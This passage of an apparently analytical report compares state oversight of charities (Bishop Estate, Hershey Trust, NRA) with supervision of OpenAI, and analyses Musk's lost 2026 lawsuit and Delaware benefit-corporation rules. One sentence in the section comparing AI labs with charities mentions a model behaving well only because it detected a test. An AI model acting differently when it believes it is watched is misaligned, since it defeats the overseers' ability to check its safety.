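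The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) succeeded more quickly. It had been auditing the estate since 1996 and threatened to withdraw the estate's tax exemption unless all five trustees left. *IRS wants trustees ousted* (Daysog, 1999) explained that the IRS could not remove the trustees itself. But losing the exemption could have cost the estate more than $750 million. On May 7, 1999, nine days after the Senate's vote, Judge Kevin Chang temporarily removed four trustees and accepted the fifth's temporary resignation.

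The estate settled with the IRS that December. It agreed to keep the old trustees out permanently, hire a chief executive and give an independent auditor unrestricted access to its staff and documents. The IRS would monitor the estate closely for five years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bishop Estate to Pay IRS $9-Million but Retain Its Tax-Exempt Status* (1999). A court-appointed committee recommended cutting trustees' pay to $97,500 a year.

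Bronster had sought as much as $200 million from the old trustees. Under a settlement that her successor proposed in October 2000, the charity's insurer would pay $25 million, and the former trustees would pay nothing and admit no misconduct, according to *Insurer to Pay $25-Million to Settle Dispute in Hawaii* (Greene, 2000). Randall Roth, a law professor and another author of "Broken Trust", said this made "a mockery of our trust law". Jan Dill, who represented a group of parents and alumni, thought a longer fight would not have helped the children. The result changed how the charity worked but gave future trustees little reason to fear losing their own money.

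### The Hershey Trust

The trust that funds the Milton Hershey School, a Pennsylvania school for children from poor families, also controls the Hershey chocolate company. In 2002 the trust owned 31 percent of the company's common stock but held 77 percent of the votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hershey Trust Decides to Kiss Off All Bids*. The OpenAI Foundation similarly owns a minority of OpenAI's stock but has the power to choose the board.

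In July 2002 the trustees announced that they wanted to sell the controlling stake and spread the money among other investments. Hershey's stock jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*). Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, sued to stop the sale. He mainly feared that lost jobs and tax revenue would devastate the town of Hershey. The company employed about 6,200 people in the area, according to Convenience Store News' *Pennsylvania Looks to Block Hershey Sale*. Fisher won a temporary injunction, and in September the trustees rejected every offer.

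Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost Hershey's stockholders about $2.7 billion. The trust's 31 percent share of that loss would be roughly $840 million, which it could have spent on the school. The trust's 1909 deed requires the trustees to support the school, not to preserve jobs in the town, so Fisher may have made the charity poorer to protect people it was not created to help.

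August Memmi, a supervisor in the township that includes Hershey, took the other side. He told Florida Trend that the company was the core of the community and that outsiders might not understand this. An attorney general also represents the general public, which includes the people of a town. But if attorneys general can use charity law to protect any local interest, a charity's stated purpose no longer limits them. For example, a future attorney general of California could oppose a merger that would make OpenAI safer, on the grounds that it would move jobs to Texas.

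Fisher's successors supervised the trust repeatedly. In May 2013 Attorney General Kathleen Kane ended an investigation of more than two years into the charity's purchase of a golf course for $17 million and a roadside market for $8.6 million. She found no breach of duty, but the trust accepted new limits on its directors' pay. The agreement also limited how many of Hershey's boards one person could join, according to the Hershey Trust Company. It was the third agreement about the charity's governance in 11 years, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Settlement ends Hershey charity probe, imposes rules on board* (2013). OpenAI's critics have similarly complained about overlapping membership on its two boards.

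Three years later Kane's office was investigating whether the trust had kept to the 2013 agreement and whether its directors had received more than the agreed pay. The resulting settlement set directors' pay at $110,000 a year and limited directors to ten years of service. Five had to leave, according to FOX43's *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016). The trust must also give the attorney general 30 days' notice before electing a new director, with details of the candidate's experience and relationships with current directors.

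California's memorandum with OpenAI has no such rule. Clause 19 did not require OpenAI to tell Bonta before it put David Vélez and Robin Vince on both of its boards in July 2026. A rule like Hershey's would have let him ask beforehand why the new directors needed to sit on both.

Minnesota took a harder line with the Otto Bremer Trust, a foundation that owned most of a regional bank. Attorney General Keith Ellison investigated the trustees and took them to public trial, and in 2022 the judge removed one of them. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a group that monitors foundations, argued in *Bremer Trust Decision a Step Forward in Accountability* (2022) that the trial and the 103-page decision educated the public, because similar disputes are usually settled in private. OpenAI's year of negotiation with Jennings and Bonta produced no comparable public record.

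### The Trump Foundation and the NRA

New York has sued two charities linked to prominent Republicans. One of them, the Donald J. Trump Foundation, was small. The case against it began with newspaper reports in 2016 that Trump had used its money for his own purposes. The state sued in June 2018, accusing Trump and his three eldest children of repeatedly misusing the charity, including to help his political career. That December, the foundation agreed to close under court supervision. In November 2019, a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million to eight nonprofits as part of a settlement with Attorney General Letitia James (Common Dreams, 2019).

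The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's best-known gun rights group, was much larger and fought for years. It is a nonprofit chartered in New York but headquartered in Virginia. After press reports in 2019 about its executives' spending, James investigated and in August 2020 asked a court to dissolve it. The NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas, where it hoped to reincorporate, but a judge dismissed the filing because it was not made in good faith.

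In 2022 New York judge Joel Cohen refused to consider dissolving the NRA. He thought the alleged misconduct had mainly hurt the NRA and its members, and so did not justify shutting it down. The rest of the case went to a jury in Manhattan. Wayne LaPierre, who had led the NRA for more than 30 years, announced his resignation days before the trial began.

In February 2024 the jury found that LaPierre had breached his duties and cost the NRA $5.4 million. He had already repaid about $1 million and owed the rest. The jury ordered the former treasurer, Wilson Phillips, to pay $2 million. It also found that the NRA had mismanaged its assets, made false statements in its official filings and broken state whistleblower rules.

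James then asked Cohen to appoint a monitor to oversee the NRA's finances. Cohen refused in July 2024, although he barred LaPierre from paid positions there for ten years. The NRA had new leaders by then, and Cohen thought a monitor would cost a great deal and risk intruding on an organization whose main business is political speech. A judge could raise the same two objections to a monitor at an AI laboratory, since much of what its products produce is speech.

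### How many people supervise charities

Cases on this scale take years of work, and most states have few people to do it. In *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016) surveyed state charity offices in 2013 and 2014 for Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute. They counted about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 jurisdictions. The average of between seven and eight each is misleading because a few large offices employ many of them.

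| Full-time staff, or the equivalent | Share of jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | 31% |
| 1 to 2.9 | 21% |
| 3 to 4.9 | 15% |
| 5 to 9.9 | 15% |
| 10 or more | 19% |

Suppose a state's only charity lawyer, who spends half her time on consumer cases, hears in the same week about a fake veterans' charity and about conflicts of interest on a hospital chain's board. She will probably pursue the fake charity, because she can stop it with a few letters. The hospital case would require accountants, months of interviews and a fight with lawyers paid from the hospital's funds.

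The survey suggests that many offices make this choice. Sixty-two percent of the officials interviewed named fundraising abuses as one of their most common areas of enforcement, compared with 36 percent who named the governance of charities. Ninety-eight percent of offices wrote to charities as a form of enforcement, 88 percent reached settlements, and 79 percent used litigation such as injunctions. The researchers did not ask how often offices use each method, so the share of cases that reach a court may be tiny.

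Attorneys general have a respectable reason to settle quietly. They are supposed to protect a charity's assets as well as enforce the law, and a public accusation may frighten away donors. If a food bank's treasurer has lent himself $20,000 of its money, a private agreement to repay it may help hungry people more than a lawsuit would. Quiet settlements are harder to defend when a charity is too rich to need donations.

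The data are more than ten years old, and two of the report's writers had worked in the charity offices of New York and California, so they may have been sympathetic to such offices. A later Urban Institute brief used the same survey to show that staffing was related to how much enforcement an office did. Respondents were promised anonymity, so readers cannot look up Delaware. Jennings hired a law firm and a financial adviser, which suggests that her own staff could not have handled OpenAI alone.

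California has one of the larger offices, but most of its cases are much smaller than OpenAI's. In one, Bonta won a settlement of nearly $1.2 million from the Valley Rock Foundation over self-dealing, according to NASCO (2025), the national association of charity officials. The OpenAI Foundation's stock was worth more than 100,000 times as much at the end of 2025. That makes clause 20 of the memorandum useful, since it requires the Foundation to pay for experts, though only for changes that require notice.

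### Approving a deal and supervising afterwards

When a transaction needs an attorney general's approval, the office has more leverage before the deal closes than after. The parties must provide information to get a decision, and the deal can't proceed until they have one. After closing, the office has to find problems itself, and delay helps the people it supervises.

The table compares the largest cases. The times run from the event that set off each case to the main result.

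| Case | What set it off | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross of California | A transaction, then consumer groups' complaints | About 2 years | $3.2 billion for health charities |
| CareFirst | A transaction needing approval | 14 months | Refusal, then a new law and new directors |
| Bishop Estate | Protests by parents and students, and a newspaper essay | 21 months | Removal of all five trustees |
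| Hershey, 2002 | An announced sale | About 2 months | The trust kept the company |
| Trump Foundation | Newspaper reports | About 3 years | Closure and a $2 million payment |
| NRA | Press reports | More than 5 years | Repayments and a ban on LaPierre, but no monitor |

The two quickest cases, Hershey and CareFirst, both began with a transaction. The Blue Cross case did too, but regulators there had approved the change before they asked for any payment, and the case took slightly longer than the Bishop Estate's. Fisher needed about two months in the Hershey case because one court order could keep everything as it was. James needed more than five years from the first press reports to the last major ruling, partly because she had to prove what the NRA's executives had done with its money.

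But refusing a deal did not make the directors behave better afterwards, as CareFirst's payment to its former chief executive, William Jews, showed. California tries to deal with this problem in its regulation of hospitals. A nonprofit hospital needs the attorney general's consent before a sale. The attorney general can attach conditions, such as keeping an emergency room open for several years, and must then check that the buyer keeps them. The October 2025 conditions on OpenAI resemble this system, except that many of them have no end date.

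Continuing supervision has often been weak as well. Pennsylvania made three agreements with the Hershey Trust by 2013 and still had to investigate it again in 2016. The state may have failed to enforce the earlier agreements, or a changing board may have needed repeated scrutiny. Either way, Pennsylvania learned that the trust might have broken the agreement because someone in the attorney general's office went back to check.

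The Bishop Estate's agreement with the IRS is the best model. It relied on an auditor who could see every document and whom the estate could not dismiss arbitrarily, so the IRS did not have to depend on what the trustees chose to tell it. No independent person checks whether the information OpenAI supplies for its quarterly meetings with Bonta's office is complete. Bonta could use his investigative powers to check, but he would first have to suspect that something was missing.

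Even the Hawaiian model had limits. Book excerpts about the affair, published in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin as *Legacy Betrayed* (2006), criticized the interim trustees for having "handed the keys to the old guard". Greene had reported in 2000 that many employees appointed by the former trustees were still in their jobs and still loyal to them.

### Elections, jobs and tax revenue

Most American attorneys general are elected, so they have reason to think about how a case will look to voters. Fisher's suit against the Hershey sale was popular in Pennsylvania, where he was running for governor. The politics don't make the suit wrong, but they may explain why he acted so quickly on behalf of the town and why the cost to the school received less attention.

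Elections can also encourage an official to pursue a charity for its politics. During her 2018 campaign, James called the NRA a "terrorist organization". The NRA argued that her case was political revenge, but Cohen rejected that claim because the record showed serious misconduct. A jury later found much of it proved. The courts therefore prevented the worst abuse, closing an organization because of its views, without protecting executives who had misused its money.

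An investigation can do harm that a court might not be able to undo. For example, an attorney general who thinks a laboratory's chatbot gives biased answers about an election could use his authority over charities to demand thousands of internal messages about how the laboratory trains its models. Even if he never sued, the laboratory might change the answers to end the investigation. OpenAI has two supervisors, which makes it less likely to be ignored but doubles the number of officials who could misuse their powers.

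Appointed attorneys general are still subject to politics. Hawaii's governor appoints the state's attorney general, and Bronster lost her job because the Senate would not confirm her. Voters might have kept her, since the Honolulu Star-Bulletin described her as arguably Cayetano's most popular appointee. An elected attorney general has some protection from legislators who work for a rich charity.

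A state may also profit from the organization it supervises. According to an August 2026 report cited by the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital during the year, about half of it connected with Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. California would lose some of that income if OpenAI moved to Texas.

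The clause in California's memorandum that keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state can be read the same way. Jobs in San Francisco have no obvious connection to whether AGI benefits humanity, and the mission is meant to serve people elsewhere as much as Californians. An attorney general who valued the headquarters might hesitate to demand something that could drive OpenAI away.

The clause also has a legal purpose, because California's authority over OpenAI as a charity rests largely on OpenAI's activities and assets in the state. A move could weaken that authority and lead to years of argument over it. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the Bishop Estate's interim trustees alleged that their predecessors had asked lawyers about converting the charity to a business and moving its headquarters to another state to escape state and federal scrutiny. Bonta was right to make such a move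 difficult, even if he was also thinking of jobs.

He also sued OpenAI in November 2026 despite the state's interest in its success. That is good but not conclusive evidence that money has not captured his office. His suit asks for penalties and safer testing, which OpenAI can probably afford. A suit to undo the recapitalization would test his independence better, because it could threaten OpenAI's funding and public listing. Delaware has its own financial interest, since it earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. Jennings nevertheless pressed OpenAI to change its plan, which is unlikely to have improved Delaware's reputation for leaving companies alone.

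### How far an AI laboratory resembles these charities

These cases most resemble OpenAI's where the question is about money or control. Larsen judged whether $1.37 billion was a fair price for CareFirst, and Jennings's advisers had to judge whether 26 percent was a fair share of OpenAI. Trustees who awarded themselves $1 million each would be as easy to criticize at an AI laboratory as at a school. If the allegations about directors' stakes in OpenAI's suppliers lead to a case, an attorney general will know how to investigate it.

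Safety is harder to police than finances. An accountant could compare two sets of accounts and find the $350 million that the Bishop Estate's trustees had moved. No comparable document would show that a test environment had a flaw or that a model behaved well only because it had detected a test. Most of the people who understood the problem would work for the company, and they might disagree about how serious it was.

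Officials have also dealt with harm that does not appear in a charity's accounts. In Hawaii, the court appointed a fact finder, Patrick Yim, to look into the Kamehameha Schools. He found that one trustee, Lindsey, had repeatedly overruled the school's president and principals and intimidated staff, and that the other trustees knew or should have known what she was doing. An independent team of school inspectors called the school's governance "dysfunctional". An attorney general could similarly ask outside researchers to examine an AI laboratory's tests. The researchers would need access to the models themselves, however, and few would be both expert enough and free of ties to the company or its competitors.

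The Bishop Estate's critics also had advantages that OpenAI's critics lack. Parents could see that teachers were frightened, and students could march through Honolulu. The people OpenAI is supposed to benefit cannot see inside its laboratories and may never know that a dangerous test took place. Hugging Face discovered the July 2026 attack because it was the victim. If a similar attack had damaged only OpenAI's own computers, only its employees would have been likely to report it. The California attorney general's anonymous complaint system is therefore likely to matter more for a laboratory than the press reports and parents' protests that prompted several of these cases.

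AI labs differ from these charities most in how quickly they can act. The fastest of the large charity cases took about two months, because the attorney general only had to stop a sale that the trust had announced in advance. A lab may decide to release a model within days, and it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. An attorney general who took 21 months to act, as Hawaii's did, would be acting after several newer models had replaced the one under investigation.

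## What Musk's trial decided and what it left open

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury found that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims the same day. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

### The claims that went to trial

On Friday, April 24, just before the trial began, the judge granted Musk's request to "streamline" his case, which removed his fraud claims. Fortune (2026) counted two claims left of the 26 in his November 2024 complaint. The verdict form also included a third claim, against Microsoft (Chakraborty, *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*).

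| Claim | Defendants | What Musk had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the OpenAI Foundation | His gifts created a trust with a specific purpose, and the defendants did not keep to it |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI Group PBC | They unfairly kept a benefit that his gifts had made possible |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of trust | Microsoft | A breach took place, and Microsoft knowingly helped |

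Without the fraud claims, Musk no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman were lying when they made their promises. But the case now depended mainly on whether his donations had created a trust. If they were ordinary gifts, the first and third claims would fail and the second would be much weaker.

OpenAI could win by disproving any of these points or by proving one of its own defenses. The first was the statute of limitations. Another was laches, which bars a plaintiff whose unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant. OpenAI also argued that Musk had "unclean hands", meaning that his own misconduct in the same matter should prevent him from winning. It cited his attempts to hire its employees for a rival AI business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

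### The evidence about the mission

Musk testified first and was on the stand for three days. He told jurors the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to the Associated Press report *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026).

Musk's best documents dated from 2015. When Altman texted him asking for $30 million over five years, Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," and added that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. A few weeks later, Altman described his plan for a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Musk's lawyers argued that this exchange set the condition on his gifts. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued in closing that the money came without conditions, so Musk had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, *Jury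 dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The messages show that Musk cared about OpenAI's structure before he donated. They are weaker evidence of the terms of a gift, because neither man wrote down what would happen to the money if the plan changed. A donor who tells a food bank, "I'm giving because you serve hot meals," has explained her reasons, but she has set a condition only if the food bank agrees to spend the money on nothing else.

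The evidence from 2017 was worse for Musk. By then the founders believed they needed a for-profit arm to raise billions of dollars, and they disagreed about who would control it. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to make it part of Tesla. Altman said the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". If Musk was willing to run a for-profit OpenAI himself, it is hard to believe he gave his money on the condition that there would never be one.

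Musk's side could reply that he never agreed to the version his co-founders set up without him. An entry in Brockman's journal helped on this point. He wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The entry suggests that Brockman felt he owed something to Musk, but it is much weaker evidence of what he owed to the charity, which was the subject of the lawsuit.

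To prove a breach, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI's leaders had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" since 2019 by moving its employees and intellectual property into the company. He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Brockman disclosed during the trial that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world.

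That figure is good evidence against the charge that OpenAI's leaders had emptied the charity, but not against the charge that they had changed its purpose. A museum that sold its paintings for $200 billion would be rich but would no longer be a museum. Molo's comparison also has a weakness, because the nonprofit's board kept the legal power to control the company.

Much of the testimony was about Altman's honesty. Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described the board's decision to fire him in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, said he had spent months collecting evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception. Altman admitted that he had "told the occasional lie", and five witnesses called him dishonest, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. This evidence would have been more useful for the fraud claims Musk had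 dropped, but it could still have helped him explain why he sued late if jurors believed Altman had misled him about what OpenAI was doing.

OpenAI called Musk's co-plaintiff, Shivon Zilis, as a witness, and her testimony did not support his account of the founding commitments. Musk missed the closing arguments on May 14 because he was in Beijing with President Trump's delegation. OpenAI's lawyers pointed this out to the jury.

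The jurors heard very little about AI safety, although it was central to OpenAI's mission. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence or arguing at length about it. When jurors asked about safety, she did not let the lawyers respond. Outside the jury's presence, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

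Her ruling was probably right for a dispute over the terms of Musk's gifts. But it shows that a donor can win such a case without the court considering whether a laboratory's models are safe. A verdict for Musk might have restored the nonprofit structure without establishing how much testing OpenAI's models need before release.

### An advisory jury and its verdict

The jury only advised the judge. In an ordinary suit for damages, the parties have a right to a jury, and the judge normally has to accept its verdict if enough evidence supports it. Musk's remaining claims were mainly equitable, which means he was asking for the kinds of orders that judges have traditionally made themselves, such as an order to return charitable property. A judge can ask a jury for its opinion on these claims but has to make the final decision.

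Gonzalez Rogers gave the jurors a form with eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Question 1 was whether the statute of limitations barred the claim for breach of charitable trust, and Question 3 was whether it barred the claim for unjust enrichment. If the jurors answered yes to both, they were to skip all the other questions, including those about Microsoft, laches and unclean hands.

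The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 on Monday morning. At 10:23 the judge interrupted a hearing about remedies to announce that they had finished. All nine had answered yes to both questions.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims against all the defendants, including Microsoft. Law360 reported that she told the parties "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she had therefore been ready to dismiss the claims immediately. She formally adopted the verdict in a written order on May 20.

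The jury's unanimity may matter less on appeal than it appears to. An advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The appeals court would review the judge's own findings, and could reverse her findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong. The judge suggested that Musk would therefore still have a difficult appeal, because whether he sued in time was a factual question, Goldman (2026) wrote in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk may have more success arguing that she applied the wrong legal rule about when the time limit started, since appeals courts decide questions of law for themselves.

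### How the time limits worked

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported cut-offs of August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. These dates are counted back from when he sued, and he did not add Microsoft until his November 2024 complaint.

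| Claim | Time limit | Date Musk sued | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 3 years | November 14, 2024 | November 14, 2021 |

If the time on a claim started to run before its cut-off, Musk was too late.

The time limit for suing usually starts when the wrong is complete. California courts can delay the start if the plaintiff did not know about the wrong and had no reason to suspect it. Suppose a woman gives a food bank $50,000 for a children's kitchen, and the food bank secretly sells the kitchen in March 2020. She finds out in January 2022. A three-year limit would normally end in March 2023, but because she discovered the sale late, she may have until January 2025. But if she read a newspaper report of the sale in June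 2020, she had reason to ask questions then, and her time would probably run out in June 2023.

Reassurance can have a similar effect. If the woman asks about the newspaper report and the director says the kitchen has only closed for repairs, she can argue that she reasonably believed him. Her argument is stronger if he has a duty to be honest with her, but it fails once she has good reason to doubt what he said.

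Musk said he realized only in late 2022, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI, that Altman and Brockman had broken their commitments. He also argued that the breach wasn't complete until that deal, in 2023. On either date, all three of his claims would have been in time, though the unjust enrichment claim would have met its limit by only a few months.

The defendants argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's money years before the time limits ran out. His direct donations stopped in 2017, and even his last rent payment, in September 2020, came almost eleven months before the first cut-off. OpenAI also set up its capped-profit company in 2019 and announced it publicly that March. If Musk learned enough from the announcement to sue for breach of trust, his time to do so ended in March 2022, more than two years before he filed.

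The jurors did not explain why they rejected Musk's account. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), citing The New York Times, says they found that he knew about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. FindLaw says they found that he knew before 2021. The verdict form covered only whether he sued too late, so neither date is a jury finding. The jurors may have believed that he knew, or that he should have known from public announcements.

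The verdict is easy to defend if the breach was the creation of the for-profit company, because Musk had left the board after a dispute about that idea and had the money and lawyers to investigate. It is less obviously right if the breach was the 2023 deal. The caps on investors' profits formally ended only with the recapitalization in October 2025, so Musk's claim, reported by Daily Journal, that the 2023 deal removed them is overstated. But his lawyers noted that Microsoft's stake under the deal grew by 20 percent a year. At that rate it would double in about four years, which could leave the charity much less than it expected in 2019.

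Gonzalez Rogers had also thought the question was open. Before the trial, she twice refused to end the case on timing grounds because the two sides disagreed about the facts. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, an analysis of the verdict, used a partly automated process to draft a motion for each side and judged both strong. That is weak evidence about how a court would rule, but it fits her decision to send the question to trial.

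The time limit works against donors when a charity gradually becomes a business, because the charity may never take a single step that is both obviously wrong and recent enough to sue over. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the company, that investors' profits were capped, and that he had lost nothing. By 2024 the change was far clearer, but the time limit had passed.

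OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision" because the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Musk called the verdict "a calendar technicality". Savitt is right that the finding depended on evidence about Musk's conduct, but the verdict form had no question about his motives.

### The attorney general has longer

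Musk's delay does not count against California's attorney general. Section 12596 of the state's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years after a claim arises to sue a charity or its directors and officers to enforce a charitable trust or recover charitable property. The table compares this with the three years Musk had, assuming the time started at each event.

| Event | Donor's three years end | Attorney general's ten years end |
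|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its capped-profit company, March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2029 |
| Microsoft's $10 billion deal, 2023 | 2026 | 2033 |
| Recapitalization, October 2025 | October 2028 | October 2035 |

In late 2026, then, Rob Bonta could still sue over almost anything OpenAI has done since its first year. The extra time makes sense because an attorney general is responsible for thousands of charities and often learns about problems years later. It also lets him use evidence from other people's lawsuits, such as Brockman's journal and the testimony about Altman, which came out in Musk's case at no cost to Bonta.

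Rob Bonta's difficulty is his conditional promise not to oppose the recapitalization in court, not the deadline for suing. The ten-year limit is California law, so Kathy Jennings would have to rely on Delaware's rules if she sued there.

### Questions the verdict left open

The verdict did not settle whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust. Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that he could sue and that the evidence was strong enough for a jury to consider, but not that a trust existed. Molo said after the verdict that the evidence of a breach was "quite strong". Most legal analysts thought Musk had a weak case, according to a Fortune article by Jeremy Kahn that Goldman quotes. Musk's lack of a written agreement makes the analysts' view more convincing, but no court has ruled on the question.

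The jury also did not decide whether OpenAI or its leaders breached a trust. The jurors found that Musk's claims were late and stopped there, as instructed on the verdict form, so Law360's statement that they had "cleared" OpenAI could mislead. Savitt went too far when he said the jurors had found that Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts", as did Musk when he said that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

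The October 2025 recapitalization raises the hardest of the remaining questions because it happened more than a year after Musk sued. California courts sometimes treat a series of wrongs as separate claims, each with its own time limit, so a donor could argue that the recapitalization was a new breach and that the three-year limit for suing over it ends in October 2028.

The answer may depend on the donor's complaint. A donor who objects that OpenAI became a business is probably repeating Musk's complaint about 2019, and a court is unlikely to let a later step revive it. A donor who objects that the charity got too little stock in exchange for its right to profits above the caps has a newer complaint, since there was no exchange to challenge before 2025. That donor would have to show that the price violated the terms of a particular gift, which would be difficult if OpenAI had spent the gift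 years earlier. An attorney general is better placed to challenge the price, because he can sue on behalf of the charity as a whole.

### Where the case stands

The May ruling did not end the lawsuit, because Gonzalez Rogers had left Musk's antitrust and other competition claims for a second phase. A losing party can normally appeal only when a court has decided the whole case. On May 19 Musk's lawyers asked her for an exception under Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows a judge to enter final judgment on some of the claims if there is no good reason to wait.

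As of Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which cites court filings up to August 10, 2026, she had not done so, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. On November 26, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that he had said he would appeal. The available reports therefore suggest that the court has not entered final judgment on the charity claims and that briefing has not begun in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

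IBTimes Australia wrote that Musk's lawyers were already appealing the main verdict, but it seems to have confused this case with a separate one in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the trade secrets case in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal the secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but a win there would not revive the charity claims.

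Musk has other cases that are easy to confuse with this one. His Ninth Circuit brief of November 23, 2026, concerns a verdict for former Twitter shareholders, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026) explains. In Texas, a federal judge has set a trial for March 15, 2027, in an antitrust suit by Musk's companies over the use of ChatGPT on Apple's phones. Apple settled in September, leaving OpenAI as the only defendant.

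The second phase of the Oakland case concerns how OpenAI and Microsoft compete. Musk and xAI claim, among other things, that the two companies discouraged investors from funding rivals and that their deals over technology and computing power shut out competitors. Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubts about these claims on June 10, citing "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for further written arguments before deciding.

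On July 1 she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims, the counterclaims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). That wording appears to include the charity claims, so Musk could give up his appeal as part of a confidential antitrust settlement. No higher court would then review her view that a donor like him can sue. If the talks fail, Proctor will stay on to help her manage the antitrust claims.

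### OpenAI's claims against Musk

OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk in the same case in April 2025, a few months after he made an unsolicited $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, which the board rejected. OpenAI accuses him of unfair competition under California law and of interfering with its business prospects. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss or postpone the claims, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. On August 10, 2026, Musk and xAI filed an answer denying the main allegations.

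The counterclaims could discourage other wealthy donors from suing, since they would risk paying damages as well as their own legal fees. But few donors run a competing company or try to buy the charity they are suing, so OpenAI would have much weaker grounds for counterclaims against an ordinary donor.

OpenAI also asked the attorneys general to investigate Musk. On April 6, 2026, three weeks before the trial, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Bonta and Jennings accusing Musk of trying "to wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain", Bloomberg Law reported. An attorney general has reason to care if a buyer tries to get a charity's assets for less than they are worth. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization, well above Musk's offer. But the board had already rejected that offer, so the charity did not obviously need the state's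 protection.

The letter was also consistent with OpenAI's argument in court that the attorneys general, not Musk, should supervise the charity. Seven months later, Bonta sued OpenAI over its conduct.

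## Who can enforce a benefit corporation's purpose

Musk sued over his gifts to OpenAI's charity, but OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC) and has stockholders instead of donors. Delaware lets only stockholders sue over whether a PBC's directors are balancing profit against its public benefit. Stockholders of an unlisted company need a large holding to sue, which at OpenAI's latest valuation would be about $25 billion of stock.

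### What Delaware asks of a PBC

To become a PBC, a Delaware company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation and state in the certificate's heading that it is a PBC. Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law defines a public benefit as a "positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. For example, a bakery could promise to train former prisoners. The section sets no minimum for the money or effort the company must devote to the benefit.

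Several other rules keep investors informed. A PBC's stock certificates and its notices of stockholder meetings must disclose its status. At least every two years, section 366 also requires the company to give its stockholders a statement containing:

- the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects;
- the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress;
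- facts about the company's results, based on those standards;
- an assessment of how well it has done.

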